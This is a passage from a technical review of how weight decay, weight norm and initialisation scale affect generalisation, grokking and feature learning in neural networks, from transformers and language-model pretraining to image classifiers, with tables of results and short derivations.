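If networks generalise when weight decay brings the norm down to a critical value, those with the same design and task should generalise at similar norms. Manir and Rupa recorded the root-mean-square weight at the moment of generalisation in five networks of width 512 learning addition modulo 97. The average was 0.0219, with a standard deviation of 0.0032. Under the same weight decay, a ReLU network reached 99% test accuracy at 0.0219 and a network with GELU units, a smooth variant of ReLU, did so at 0.0236, although the ReLU network's delay was more than three times as long.

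However, the value varied. In a transformer, it fell from 0.0254 to 0.0160 when weight decay increased from 1 to 5. Each configuration had only one run, so chance may account for some of the differences.

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, made more precise measurements with 12 to 16 runs per setting. For addition modulo 59 in a two-layer network, the weight norm at generalisation stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 while the share of pairs used for training ranged from 30% to 65%. It fell with stronger weight decay, from about 63 at μ = 0.3 to 49 at μ = 3. The norm was also larger for larger tasks, rising from 42 for addition modulo 29 to 67 for modulo 97.

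They then tested whether the network has to reach this norm. After it had memorised the training pairs, they held its norm at a fixed multiple of the critical value for the rest of training. With η = 0.001, the median times to reach 90% test accuracy were:

| Norm held at | Steps to generalise |
|---|---|
| 0.85 × critical | 1,492 |
| 1.00 × critical | 4,077 |
| 1.15 × critical | 13,426 |
| 1.30 × critical | 27,925 |

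The critical norm is the value that the weight norm reaches under ordinary weight decay by the time the network generalises. It is not a threshold, because networks generalised at every norm in the table. Over most of that range, the delay grew exponentially with the norm. In a run of 20,000 steps, a network held 30% above the critical norm would have appeared never to generalise.

Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights once, to between 0.7 and 1.3 times the critical norm, and then let training continue normally. The time to generalise stayed within about 15% of its usual value. Starting with smaller weights did not speed up generalisation either, because the norm returned to its usual path. They did not test a large initialisation, so these results do not show whether its effect would disappear as easily.

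Part of the pattern depends on the task. In sparse parity, where the network has to find the few input bits that determine the answer, the norm at which the network generalised varied with the amount of training data.

### How far weight decay and long training undo a large start

The earlier three-by-three matrix, whose hidden entry stayed at α², shows how weight decay can repair a large initialisation. Decay shrinks that entry as α²e^(−2μt), so the effect of any initial scale eventually disappears. But decay also acts on the components that the data support. Their growth equation becomes

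ds/dt = 2s(λ − μ − s),

so each component settles at λ − μ, and any component with λ below μ disappears. With μ = 0.2, eigenvalues of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 would end at 0.8, 0.3 and 0. Decay has to be strong enough to remove the remains of the initial weights in the time available, but weak enough to keep what the task needs.

Networks also generalise only within a limited range of μ. Manir and Rupa trained a four-layer network with SGD from a standard initialisation and varied μ. At 10⁻⁵, the network memorised the training pairs but did not generalise within 400,000 steps. Generalisation was delayed by an average of 220,000 steps at 10⁻⁴ and about 25,000 at 10⁻³. At 2 × 10⁻³, the network could no longer fit its training data.

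The time that decay needs grows only with the logarithm of the initial scale. The table gives the number of AdamW steps that weight decay alone takes to shrink the weights to the standard scale, at a constant learning rate of 0.001:

| Initial weights | μ = 1 | μ = 0.1 | μ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × standard | 690 | 6,900 | 69,000 |
| 10 × standard | 2,300 | 23,000 | 230,000 |
| 100 × standard | 4,600 | 46,000 | 460,000 |

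Strong weight decay can therefore undo even a very large initial scale fairly quickly, provided that the network trains at all. Weak decay may take longer than the run lasts, especially if the learning rate falls during training, because the weights then shrink less at each step. Once the weights reach the standard scale, the network still has to learn good features, and more data can make this easier. In experiments by Fan and colleagues that started at eight times the standard scale, a network trained on 2,000 images with a decay of 0.005 failed to generalise, while one trained on 5,000 images with the same decay generalised without delay.

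Long training without weight decay is less reliable. It was enough for Kumar and colleagues' modular-addition network and for the molecular network started at three times the standard scale, but not for the tanh network started at twice the standard scale. Vysogorets and colleagues started a fully connected network at 1,000 times the standard scale, and 20,000 passes through the training data did not close its ten-point gap. A moderately lazy network may eventually learn useful features, but an extremely lazy one has almost no gradient left once it fits the data.

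It is unclear whether either remedy works in the most severe case, the sine networks whose test performance fell to chance, because Mehta and colleagues trained them without weight decay. Weight decay would shrink the first layer's weights and so lower the networks' frequencies, but it is not known whether they would then generalise.

In networks with layer normalisation, the total weight norm is a poor predictor of when generalisation occurs. Truong and colleagues found that in a one-layer transformer with normalisation, the total norm at generalisation varied with the learning rate and the amount of data. Only the norm of the output matrix, which sets the size of the predictions, stayed nearly constant at a given weight decay. Holding that norm above its usual value at most doubled the time to generalise. When they removed the normalisation, holding the total norm 15% above the critical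 value lengthened the time to generalise from about 6,600 steps to 74,000.

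## Small initialisation in transformers and language models

In a transformer, the initialisation scale can affect both which rule the network learns and how soon it generalises. The clearest evidence comes from an arithmetic task in which two rules fit the training data. Scales below the default also performed better in experiments on ordinary text, but those results are harder to interpret.

### Composing operations or copying the mirror pair

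In *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of nine numbers. The numbers 1 to 4 stood for adding 5, adding 1, subtracting 2 and subtracting 8. Each sequence contained two of these side by side, and the network had to apply both operations to the number just before them and ignore the rest. For example, 23 followed by 1 and 2 gives 23 + 5 + 1 = 29.

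There are 16 ordered pairs of operations, and 14 of them had correct answers in the training data. The pair (3, 4) should subtract 10, but its training answers subtracted 6. Its mirror pair, (4, 3), never appeared in training, so the network's answer for it shows which rule the network has learned. A network that has learned the separate operations, and treats (3, 4) as an exception, will subtract 10, while one that has learned to ignore the order of the operations will subtract 6. Ignoring the order also fits every training pair, because addition gives the same result in either order.

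Networks with small initial weights tended to compose the operations, while those with larger ones tended to copy the mirror pair. A two-layer network of width 400 copied the mirror pair at γ = 0.5 and composed the operations at γ = 0.8, where the initial weights are about six times smaller. In deeper networks, large initial weights often led to poor accuracy even on pairs from the training set, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the network memorising individual examples. A GPT-2 model, with several attention heads per layer, showed the same trend over four runs, though across a narrower range of γ.

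A badly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain the pattern, because Zhang and colleagues tried nine learning rates with each of three seeds. However, they recorded the highest accuracy for each of the two answers separately, and the two maxima could come from different learning rates. The results therefore show the highest accuracy reached for each answer at each initialisation scale, which may differ from the typical accuracy.

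The two kinds of network also process the sequence differently. Attention lets each position in a sequence collect information from earlier positions. In a two-layer network that copied the mirror pair, the first layer merged the two operations, and the second layer combined the result with the number they applied to. After the merger, the network represented (3, 4) and (4, 3) in nearly the same way. In a network that composed the operations, the first layer sent the number to each operation separately, and the second layer combined the results. Sequences with the same answer then had nearly parallel internal vectors, even if they contained different operations.

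Settings other than initialisation scale also matter. At γ = 0.5, raising the learning rate or the weight decay made a three-layer network more likely to compose. This makes the study's tests on more realistic data harder to interpret. On COGS, which tests whether a model can work out the meaning of new kinds of sentence, two GPT-2 models both got more than 99% right on familiar kinds, but one did considerably better on new ones. That model had smaller initial weights and stronger weight decay, so either could have caused the difference.

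### Why some tokens separate first

A transformer represents each token (a word, part of a word, or a number) by a list of adjustable numbers called an embedding. Yao, Zhang and Xu argue in *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization* that small initial weights help a network tell some tokens apart sooner than others.

One training set mixed two tasks. In the reasoning task, each operation from 11 to 20 added its own value to a number. In the memory task, each combination of a number and two operations from 1 to 10 had a randomly chosen answer. At γ = 0.3, the network learned both tasks at nearly the same speed and made no progress on held-out reasoning pairs. At γ = 0.8, it learned the reasoning task, including the held-out pairs, much faster than the memory task.

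Yao and colleagues explain this with a simplified network that adds up the embeddings and passes the sum through two weight matrices, W₁ and W₂. When all the weights are tiny, the network gives each of the V possible answers a probability of about 1/V. The embedding w_s of token s then changes according to

dw_s/dt = r_s (P_s − 1/V) W₂ᵀW₁ᵀ,

where r_s measures how often the token appears and P_s lists how often each answer occurs in the examples that contain it.

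Early in training, then, the embeddings of two equally frequent tokens can move apart only if the answers to examples containing them have different distributions. All the memory operations have the same answer distribution, so their embeddings move in the same direction. For the reasoning operations, the distribution shifts from one operation to the next. With starting numbers from 21 to 120, the average answer is 97 for examples containing operation 11 and 106 for those containing operation 20. The embeddings of the reasoning operations soon line up in numerical order, which helps the network generalise to new combinations. With large initial weights, the random embeddings differ enough for the network to memorise answers from the start.

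One of Yao and colleagues' own experiments suggests that "reasoning bias" is too broad a name for this effect. They built a second memory task whose random answers came from a range that depended on the operations. The network learned it much faster than the ordinary memory task, although neither contained a rule to discover. Early learning appears to depend on whether tokens have distinct answer distributions, as they often do in reasoning tasks.

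The evidence from real text is weaker. A GPT-2 model with γ = 0.8 learned PrOntoQA, a set of logic questions with written-out reasoning, faster than it learned a set of simple children's stories. The average cosine similarity between its token embeddings was 0.123 for the logic questions and 0.531 for the stories, so the logic tokens were easier to tell apart. But this experiment used only one initialisation scale, and text generated from logical templates may be easier to predict at any scale.

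### Pretraining on ordinary text

Hang and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5 billion parameters on 36 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, including code and mathematics. Raising γ from 0.5 to 1 reduced the validation loss at every size, by about 0.05 for the smallest model but only 0.003 for the largest.

A difference of 0.003 could easily be due to chance. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that the loss of a 300-million-parameter model trained on 200 million tokens had a standard deviation of about 0.008 across random seeds. The noise may be different at 1.5 billion parameters, but Hang and colleagues report no repeated runs that would measure it. The difference of 0.05 is much too large to be explained by noise of this size.

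They traced the shrinking benefit to two features of the architecture. One is the constant ε in RMSNorm, a normalisation layer that divides a vector h by

√(mean of the squared entries of h + ε).

The constant ε prevents division by zero and is commonly set to 10⁻⁵. At width 2,048, the mean squared entry of an embedding starts at about 5 × 10⁻⁴ for γ = 0.5, so ε has little effect. For γ = 1, it starts at 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, far below ε, so the normalised entries have a typical size of only 0.15 instead of 1. Reducing ε to 10⁻¹² lowered the loss of the 1.5-billion-parameter model by about 0.038 at γ = 1 but only 0.001 at γ = 0.5.

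The other feature is the attention sink. Each attention head (a separate copy of the attention mechanism) spreads a total weight of one over the tokens it can attend to. Trained models often put a large share of this weight on the first token, whatever it is. In the largest model, the average share was about 0.11 higher at γ = 1 than at γ = 0.5. Hang and colleagues added gated attention, which multiplies each head's output by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token. The network can then reduce a head's output without directing its attention to the first token. With ε already at 10⁻¹², gating lowered the loss by about 0.047 at γ = 1 and 0.004 at γ = 0.5.

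These figures imply that γ = 1 leads by about 0.08 at 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 0.003 before the changes. Hang and colleagues estimate that small initialisation then helps as much as adding about 79% more parameters. Gating adds about 150 million parameters to the largest model, but the model with γ = 0.5 also had them and hardly improved. It is less certain that the attention sink caused the problem. Gating reduced both the sink and the loss, but it also gave the network a new way to combine information, which might help by itself.

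They found the same pattern in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. These models had about 1.5 and 3.2 billion total parameters, with roughly 0.25 and 0.5 billion active, and were trained on 100 billion tokens. The gain from small initialisation shrank in the larger model, and the two changes restored it.

### Benchmark scores and individual tokens

Hang and colleagues also tested the modified 1.5-billion-parameter models on eight benchmarks:

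| Benchmark | Subject | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-C | science questions | 27.28 | 29.01 |
| TriviaQA | factual recall | 8.80 | 13.00 |
| MMLU | exam questions | 25.32 | 27.11 |
| HellaSwag | completing a passage | 38.74 | 43.38 |
| BBH | mixed reasoning | 28.18 | 29.50 |
| SocialIQA | social situations | 40.17 | 40.22 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 2.70 | 7.60 |
| MATH500 | competition mathematics | 6.00 | 10.00 |

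They report that the average rose from 22.47 to 24.98, a gain of 2.51 points. The individual scores for γ = 0.5 average 22.15, which would make the gain 2.83. Either gain is large compared with the noise in a similar setting. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the average benchmark score of a model with 3 billion parameters varied by only 0.5 points across three seeds, though on a different set of tests.

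The scores give limited support to the claim that small initialisation mainly improves reasoning. Both mathematics scores rose by at least four points, but so did the score for factual recall on TriviaQA, while BBH rose by only 1.3 points. Both models were also weak, and neither scored much above the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU's four-option questions.

The improvement was uneven across tokens as well. Hang and colleagues compared the probabilities the two models assigned to the correct token across 4 billion tokens of validation text. For most tokens, this probability changed little or fell slightly. The gains were largest for fairly difficult tokens, such as the results of steps in a mathematical derivation, but not for the most difficult ones, which were often rare symbols or fragments that neither model could predict.

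This pattern may not be specific to small initialisation, because any better model has little room to improve on easy tokens and little chance of predicting random ones. A comparison with a larger model trained at γ = 0.5 to the same loss would show whether small initialisation has a distinctive effect on tokens that require reasoning.

### Why the loss gets worse beyond γ = 1

The loss improved from γ = 0.5 to γ = 1 and then got worse as γ increased further. Hang and colleagues explain this through the residual connections, which add each block's update to the token's embedding e. If the updates are tiny compared with e, the network initially barely changes its input.

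Suppose the embedding has d entries, each of typical size d^(−γ). Its length is then about

√d × d^(−γ) = d^(1/2−γ).

RMSNorm rescales the entries to about one, which makes the length √d, whatever γ is. The block then multiplies the result by two random matrices. Each has entries of size d^(−γ) and changes the length by a factor of about d^(1/2−γ), so the update has length

d^(1/2) × d^(1/2−γ) × d^(1/2−γ) = d^(3/2−2γ).

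The size of the update relative to the length of the embedding is d^(1−γ). At width 2,048, this ratio is 45 for γ = 0.5, 1 for γ = 1 and 0.02 for γ = 1.5. The ratios Hang and colleagues measured followed this rule.

The same calculation helps explain why ε matters. At γ = 1 with ε = 10⁻⁵, the normalised entries are about 0.15 instead of 1, so the update is about 0.15 times as long as the embedding, roughly the same ratio as γ = 1.25 would give with a negligible ε. The unmodified model at γ = 1 therefore starts on the side of the optimum where updates are too weak.

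The balance point depends on the design of the network. If the embeddings kept the default scale and only the matrices shrank, the relative size would be d^(3/2−2γ), and the balance point would be γ = 0.75. The derivation also ignores constant factors, including the number of layers, and treats every block as two successive matrices. The feed-forward blocks in these models have a third matrix, so their updates shrink faster as γ rises. The argument explains why an optimum should exist, but γ = 1 need not be the best value for every transformer.

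### Condensation and stable rank

Condensation is the alignment of a layer's weight vectors along a few shared directions early in training. In the arithmetic task, Zhang and colleagues found that the first layer's query weights condensed in networks that composed the operations but not in those that copied the mirror pair. The embeddings did not condense, because different tokens need different vectors, but they did form a simple numerical order.

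To follow condensation during pretraining, Hang and colleagues measured the stable rank of each weight matrix, which is

(sum of the squared singular values) / (largest singular value)².

The stable rank is 4 for a matrix with four equal singular values, but only 1.03 if three of them are a tenth as large as the fourth. All the matrices started with a high stable rank because their entries were random. At γ = 1, it fell steeply early in training and then rose again, while at γ = 0.5 it declined slowly.

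The fall and rise resemble incremental learning in matrix factorisation. Hang and colleagues suggest that the model therefore learns simple rules before complicated ones, which would help it reason.

The early fall in stable rank has a simpler explanation too. A random 2,048-by-2,048 matrix has a stable rank of about 512, whatever the scale of its entries. Suppose training adds a rank-one component with singular value 1. At γ = 1, the largest singular value of the random part is only about 0.04, so the new component dominates and the stable rank drops to about 2. At γ = 0.5, that singular value is about 2, and the same update leaves the stable rank close to 512. Stable rank alone therefore cannot show that training at γ = 1 learns simpler components, because it also depends on the size of the random weights.

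### Learning rate, weight decay and training length

Hang and colleagues list one peak learning rate for each model size and do not describe tuning it separately for each γ. Adam-type optimisers change smaller weights by a larger fraction of their size, so a rate that suits γ = 1 may be too low for γ = 0.5. Some of the measured gain could come from this mismatch. They used AdamW throughout, so their results do not show what would happen with plain SGD.

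The pretraining losses also do not show that small initialisation selects a better solution among those that fit the data, as it does in matrix sensing. Each model went through its training text once, so almost every batch was new, and a lower validation loss mainly means that the model learned more from the same number of tokens. The arithmetic task is better evidence about generalisation, because networks that had learned the training pairs gave different answers to an unseen pair.

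The same group had already trained larger models for longer. In *Scalable Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning Ability of LLMs*, Hang, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested small initialisation in models with 0.9 billion parameters trained on 600 billion tokens and models with 2.4 billion parameters trained on one trillion tokens. After fine-tuning on example tasks, the average score over 15 benchmarks was higher with small initialisation, by 4.6 points for the smaller model and 3.4 points for the larger one. Before fine-tuning, the gain for the smaller model was only about 0.9 points.

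These comparisons changed the weight decay as well, from 0.1 to 1. The study's experiments with 180 million parameters separate the two effects. The table gives the average benchmark score for each combination:

| Weight decay | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.3 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.8 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 31.4 | 31.8 |
| 0.1 | 30.0 | 31.1 | 32.2 | 32.4 | 32.7 |
| 1 | 35.4 | 35.8 | 35.5 | 35.5 | 35.2 |

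At γ = 0.5, raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1 added 3.3 points. Raising γ from 0.5 to 1 added 0.5 points at a weight decay of 0.1 and took away 0.3 points at a weight decay of 1. Most of the gain in the larger models may therefore come from weight decay. When the decay was strong, weights that started at different scales also ended at similar sizes, as expected from the earlier results on weight decay.

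In the largest model, with 2.4 billion parameters, the very small initial weights produced by γ = 1 also caused sudden jumps in the loss. Hang and colleagues therefore used γ = 0.58 for their main comparison, which makes the initial weights about half as large as the default. With a weight decay of 1, the average score was 50.9 at γ = 0.58 and 50.4 at γ = 1. That difference is small enough to be chance, but it doesn't support γ = 1 as a general default. The 2026 study found a clear benefit at γ = 1 after changing ε and the attention mechanism, but only for shorter training and smaller dense models, and the weight decay is not reported.

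### Tests by other groups

All four transformer studies come from the same group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and evidence from other groups covers only parts of their claims. In *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining*, Garbers and Oh (2026) trained a 24-layer model the size of GPT-2 medium on 6 billion tokens. Raising the standard deviation of the initial weights from 0.02 to 0.08 increased validation perplexity from 21.68 to 22.20, a rise in loss of about 0.024. GPT-2 normally gives the matrices that write each block's update smaller initial weights than the other matrices, and removing this reduction raised perplexity to 21.95.

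Both results agree with the direction of the effect, but Garbers and Oh used one seed and compared the usual standard deviation of 0.02 with a larger one, 0.08, without testing smaller values. At this width, these correspond to γ of about 0.56 and 0.36. Scores on other tests were also mixed; for example, the model with larger weights did slightly better on grammatical judgements.

*Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (2026) found that initialising the output matrices of the attention and feed-forward blocks at exactly zero gave a lower loss and perplexity than using the usual standard deviation of 0.02.

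This result complicates the residual-balance argument. With output matrices of zero, the blocks initially add nothing to the embedding, as they would if γ were far above 1, yet training went better than with the default. Weak initial updates therefore cannot be the whole reason very small weights do harm. It probably matters that the other matrices kept their normal size. The gradient for an output matrix depends on the signal that reaches it, so a matrix that starts at zero can grow immediately if that signal is strong. If every matrix starts tiny, the signal is weak too, and the layers have to grow together, as the factors do in matrix factorisation.

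## Why a scale can be too small

In transformers, very small initial weights can make each block's updates too weak to change the signal passing through it. Image classifiers can also do worse at a very small scale, even when the scale is reduced by lowering only the output multiplier c, which leaves the balance inside the network unchanged. Proposed explanations differ on whether longer training or more data would remove the drop in performance.

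### The peak in image classifiers

Yeom and colleagues found that an intermediate initialisation scale worked best in every network they tested. They trained VGG-19 and ResNets of 18, 34 and 50 layers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 80 passes through the training images, and compared only settings that fitted more than 99% of those images. In the CIFAR-100 case described earlier, test accuracy was about six points higher with the best multiplier, c = 1/16, than with the default.

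Tuning only the learning rate would have missed this six-point gain in accuracy. But the experiments used plain SGD without the usual additions, and their accuracies were low for CIFAR-100. *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) reports 78.3% for a ResNet-18 on that dataset. It is unclear how much of the gain would remain with a full training recipe.

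The choice of multiplier mattered more on harder data. Yeom and colleagues made pictures of ten dog breeds with BigGAN, a pretrained model that turns a list of random numbers into an image. They set all but 32, 64 or 128 of these numbers to zero. With more numbers left active, the images varied more, the task became harder, and a poor multiplier reduced accuracy by more.

### Alignment with the sample average

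Yeom and colleagues explain the peak with a theory of a much simpler network, which has two layers of weights, ReLU units and no biases, and trains by gradient flow on the logistic loss. The data have two classes with labels y = ±1, and each input is

x = yκs + σz,

where s is a fixed direction of length one and z is standard normal noise. Here κ is the strength of the signal and σ the strength of the noise. The best possible classifier looks only at the sign of the input's component along s.

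When α is small, training has two phases. In the first, the outputs are close to zero, so the logistic loss has nearly the same slope for every training example, and easy and hard examples pull on the weights equally. Each hidden neuron soon becomes active on only one class, or on neither. A neuron that is active only on the positive class then turns towards x₊, the sum of the positive training examples. If ψ is the cosine of the angle between its weights and x₊, then

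dψ/dt ≥ ‖x₊‖(1 − Cα − ψ²),

where C depends on the data and the width of the network. The cosine therefore climbs towards √(1 − Cα) or higher, which leaves an angle of at most order √α. Dividing α by 100 divides this angle by ten. A smaller α also gives the neurons more time to turn, because the phase lasts for a time proportional to ln(1/α).

In the second phase, the outputs grow and the loss falls. Yeom and colleagues argue that the neurons' direction changes little before the loss reaches its target. This part of their argument relies on an approximation, which they checked in simulations.

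Alignment with x₊ is harmful when x₊ itself points the wrong way. In a finite sample the noise does not cancel completely, so x₊ makes an angle φ with the true direction s. For large samples,

tan²φ ≈ σ²d/(κ²n),

where d is the number of input dimensions and n the number of positive examples. One of their simulations had 50 training examples, d = 128, κ = 1.5 and σ = 1. With 25 positive examples, φ is about 56°. The best classifier then has an error of 6.7%, while one that points exactly along x₊ has an error of about 20%.

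From a larger α, the trained classifier ŵ can end anywhere in a wider cone H(α) around x₊. Let E(v) be the test error of a classifier with direction v, and E* the lowest possible error. Yeom and colleagues split the excess error into two parts:

E(ŵ) − E* = [min E(v) − E*] + [E(ŵ) − min E(v)],

where both minima are over directions v in H(α). The first bracket is over-alignment, the excess error of even the best direction in the cone. It shrinks as the cone widens and reaches zero when the cone contains s. The second bracket is over-fitting, the additional error from ending at a worse direction than the best one in the cone. Their upper bound on it rises with α. In the example, a cone extending 26° from x₊ contains classifiers with errors from about 10% to 42%.

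The theorem requires strong assumptions. Any two training examples from the same class must have a cosine similarity of at least some λ > 0, and any two from different classes must have one of at most −λ. The scale α must already be small, and the trained classifier must have length at most one, so the theorem covers only the period before the outputs become large. Earlier theorems show that networks of this kind eventually approach the classifier with the widest margin, whatever their initial scale. In this theory, over-alignment therefore results from stopping training at a finite loss.

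The theorem also does not prove that an intermediate scale is best. It gives only an upper bound on the error, which can have a minimum at an intermediate α even if the error does not. The evidence for a minimum in the error comes from the paper's simulations, where the excess error was U-shaped in α and stayed U-shaped when the models were trained to a lower loss.

More data weakens over-alignment because the sample average moves closer to the true direction. Yeom and colleagues proved that φ goes to zero if n grows fast enough relative to d, and they conclude that the best α then goes to zero too. From their bound, they predict that the best multiplier falls roughly as 1/(n²h), where h is the width, so doubling the training set should divide it by four. The best multipliers they measured in five-layer convolutional networks followed this rule closely. Part of the dependence on width arises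 simply because a wider network needs a smaller multiplier to stay equally rich.

The evidence that over-alignment causes the peak in VGG and ResNet is indirect. The theory reproduces the shape of the curve and how it changes with the amount of data, but doesn't cover SGD or deep networks.

### Neurons that get stuck

Early alignment can also prevent a network from fitting its training data. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, studied two-layer ReLU networks without assuming that the classes are well separated. They proved that when the initialisation scale α is small enough, almost every neuron either aligns with one of a few directions set by the data or becomes inactive on every training example. This takes time proportional to ln(1/α), and the network's outputs are still close to zero at the end. An inactive neuron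 has no gradient, so its weights stop changing. How small α must be depends on the data but not on the network's width, so adding neurons does not prevent the alignment.

Gradient flow from a small initial scale can fail to fit even a simple training set, despite infinitely many neurons and unlimited time. To reach zero loss, a ReLU network needs neurons pointing in many directions, and early alignment can leave some of those directions without any. A large initial scale avoids the problem, because a wide lazy network provably fits its data.

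This failure has been proved only for a constructed dataset and for gradient flow. It also appears in the training error, so it cannot explain a peak among networks that all fit more than 99% of their training examples.

### Accuracy that rises, collapses and recovers

When training starts from a very small scale, accuracy can change a great deal before the loss changes much. Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026), in *The Accuracy Well*, found that accuracy can rise quickly, fall again and recover much later. The loss hardly changes during the rise, and starts to drop noticeably only around when accuracy is lowest. Accuracy depends only on which class has the highest score, while the loss also depends on how large the scores are. If every score is around 10⁻⁶, the loss is nearly the same whichever class has the highest score.

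In a convolutional network with two hidden layers trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose without a marked dip when the initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.004. With a standard deviation of 0.0001, accuracy climbed clearly above chance, dropped sharply back towards chance and then recovered as the loss began to fall. Test accuracy followed the same path. A two-layer ReLU network trained on MNIST, with initial weights 10,000 times smaller than the default, went through the same sequence in all five runs.

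A two-layer linear network shows how an initialisation scale can be too small. Suppose the network is trained to assign four inputs to class A and a fifth to class B, and each input has its own input unit. The target matrix then has two components, with strength √4 = 2 for class A and 1 for class B. The network has H hidden units and random initial weights with standard deviation α.

At first, training adds a small multiple of the target matrix to the scores. This signal grows in proportion to Hα²t, while the random initial scores have size about √H α². After a time of about 1/√H, the signal is therefore larger than the initial scores, and the network classifies all five inputs correctly.

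Later, the weights for class A grow as e^(2t) and those for class B as e^t. The fifth input belongs to class B, and its score for B grows as Hα²e^(2t). Its score for A should be zero, but the two sets of random weights overlap slightly by chance, which gives that score a size of about √H α²e^(3t). Once t exceeds ½ ln H, or 4.6 for 10,000 hidden units, the score for A is larger in size, and the network misclassifies the input as A if that score is positive. Every score contains the factor α², so if α is small enough, the loss has still barely changed at this point. Accuracy recovers only after the class A component reaches its target and stops growing, which lets the class B component catch up.

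Gusev and colleagues proved an extreme version of this for random assignments of many inputs to many classes. In the limit of a vanishing initialisation scale and a large, sufficiently wide network, accuracy rises to 100% during training, falls to zero, then returns to 100% and stays there. If each class has exactly one input, all the components have the same strength, and accuracy in a two-layer network never falls. For linear networks with three or more layers and random initialisation, they proved the rise and the fall but not the recovery.

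The evidence for ReLU networks comes from experiments rather than a theorem. On MNIST, when accuracy was lowest, the network assigned nearly all test images to a single class, as it might if one component dominated. The dip in accuracy was shallower with Adam, and giving each output a trainable bias nearly eliminated it. Many standard image classifiers have such biases, so the effect may be rarer in practice than in these experiments.

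### How a fixed training budget can mislead

The accuracy well is a temporary dip in accuracy during training, but comparing networks after a fixed number of steps can make it look like an effect of scale. If all the CIFAR-10 runs had stopped while the network with the smallest weights was in its dip, that network would have scored near chance and the one with the largest weights much better, even though the first was about to recover.

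Slow escape from zero can be misleading in the same way, even without a dip. In the earlier example with eigenvalues 1, 0.5 and 0.1, a run from α = 0.01 has fitted 96% of the weakest component by t = 50, while a run from α = 0.001 has fitted only 18%. By t = 100, both have fitted more than 99.9%. If the test data depend on the weakest component, the smaller scale looks worse at t = 50 only because its run is unfinished.

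SGD does not remove the wait. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* models SGD as a continuous process with random noise. The components still appear in order of strength, and the noise mainly changes how long each transition takes.

These delays could explain why the penalty for strong feature learning disappeared when Atanasov and colleagues trained for longer. However, their networks received fresh data at every step, so longer training also meant more examples. More data should also weaken over-alignment, so the result fits either explanation.

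Some networks generalise poorly at a tiny scale even after training has finished. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, trained fully connected networks of width h until they classified every training example by a set margin. Training changed from lazy to rich at around c√h = 1. Below about c√h = 10⁻⁴, test error rose steeply, and networks with different random initial weights gave increasingly different predictions. Geiger and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

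### Where lazy training generalises better

For some networks, the lazy regime gives lower test error. Geiger and colleagues varied c over eleven orders of magnitude and subtracted each network's initial output. Their training sets, which included EMNIST (handwritten letters) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), each had 10,000 images, with the classes merged into two groups.

| Network | Data | Better regime |
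|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, EMNIST, CIFAR-10 | lazy |
| Fully connected | MNIST, each image reduced to ten numbers | rich, by a small margin |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | rich |
| Convolutional | Fashion-MNIST | a narrow intermediate range |

Random variation between runs does not explain the advantage of lazy training. Averaging the outputs of 20 independently trained networks removes most of that variation. On Fashion-MNIST, the averaged lazy networks still did better than the averaged rich ones.

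Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022), in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, propose that the features learned in rich training are too sparse for these tasks. In a two-layer network trained in the rich regime, the number of distinct hidden units ends up at most proportional to the number of training examples, however wide the network is. The trained function therefore has a limited number of sharp creases, while a lazy network uses all its random units and computes a smoother function. Sparse features suit targets that depend on only a few directions of the input much better than targets that vary smoothly in every direction.

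Petrini and colleagues worked out how fast the test error falls as the number of training examples n grows. Their targets were random functions on a sphere in d dimensions. If the target is smooth enough, the squared error falls as n^(−β), where

β = 2d/(d − 1) for lazy training and β = (d + 2)/(d − 1) for rich training.

In two dimensions, the exponent is 4 in both the lazy and rich regimes. In five dimensions, it is 2.5 in the lazy regime and 1.75 in the rich regime, so with ten times as many examples, the error falls by a factor of about 316 in the lazy regime but only 56 in the rich one. The two exponents are equal when the target is rough enough.

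The general formula comes from a heuristic argument, though simulations with a constant target in two, three and five dimensions supported it. In most of the simulations in the rich regime, a slight penalty on the weights produced the sparse solution. Small initial weights without a penalty also gave sparse networks, with the predicted error rates.

Image recognition may be a smooth task in this sense, because slightly distorting a picture rarely changes what it shows. To test this, Petrini and colleagues distorted test images so that each pixel moved by about one position on average. They divided the change this caused in a network's output by the change caused by random noise of the same size. On three image datasets, the ratio was consistently lower for lazy fully connected networks than for rich ones. This supports the explanation but does not show that sensitivity to distortions caused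 the rich networks' higher error. The explanation does not extend to the best convolutional networks, which become less sensitive to distortions as they learn features. Petrini and colleagues regard that difference as unexplained.

Rich training can also make a network rely on a misleading feature. Nam and colleagues wrote the correct label into the first ten pixels of every MNIST training image and a random label into those of every test image. A fully trained four-layer network relied on these pixels and generalised poorly. When they trained only the last layer, the network used the whole image and generalised better. The rule that worked in training no longer held in the test, which makes this a different problem from ordinary overfitting. The experiment froze layers instead of changing the initialisation scale, so it supports only the general point that stronger feature learning can hurt.

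### Learning rate and SGD noise

A comparison of scales can also mislead because the range of usable learning rates changes with the scale. Sclocchi, Geiger and Wyart (2023), in *Dissecting the Effects of SGD Noise in Distinct Regimes of Deep Learning*, measured test error across multipliers c and noise levels T = η/B, where B is the batch size. They trained until the hinge loss was exactly zero, which happens once the network correctly classifies every training example by a set margin, so differences in training time could not distort the comparison.

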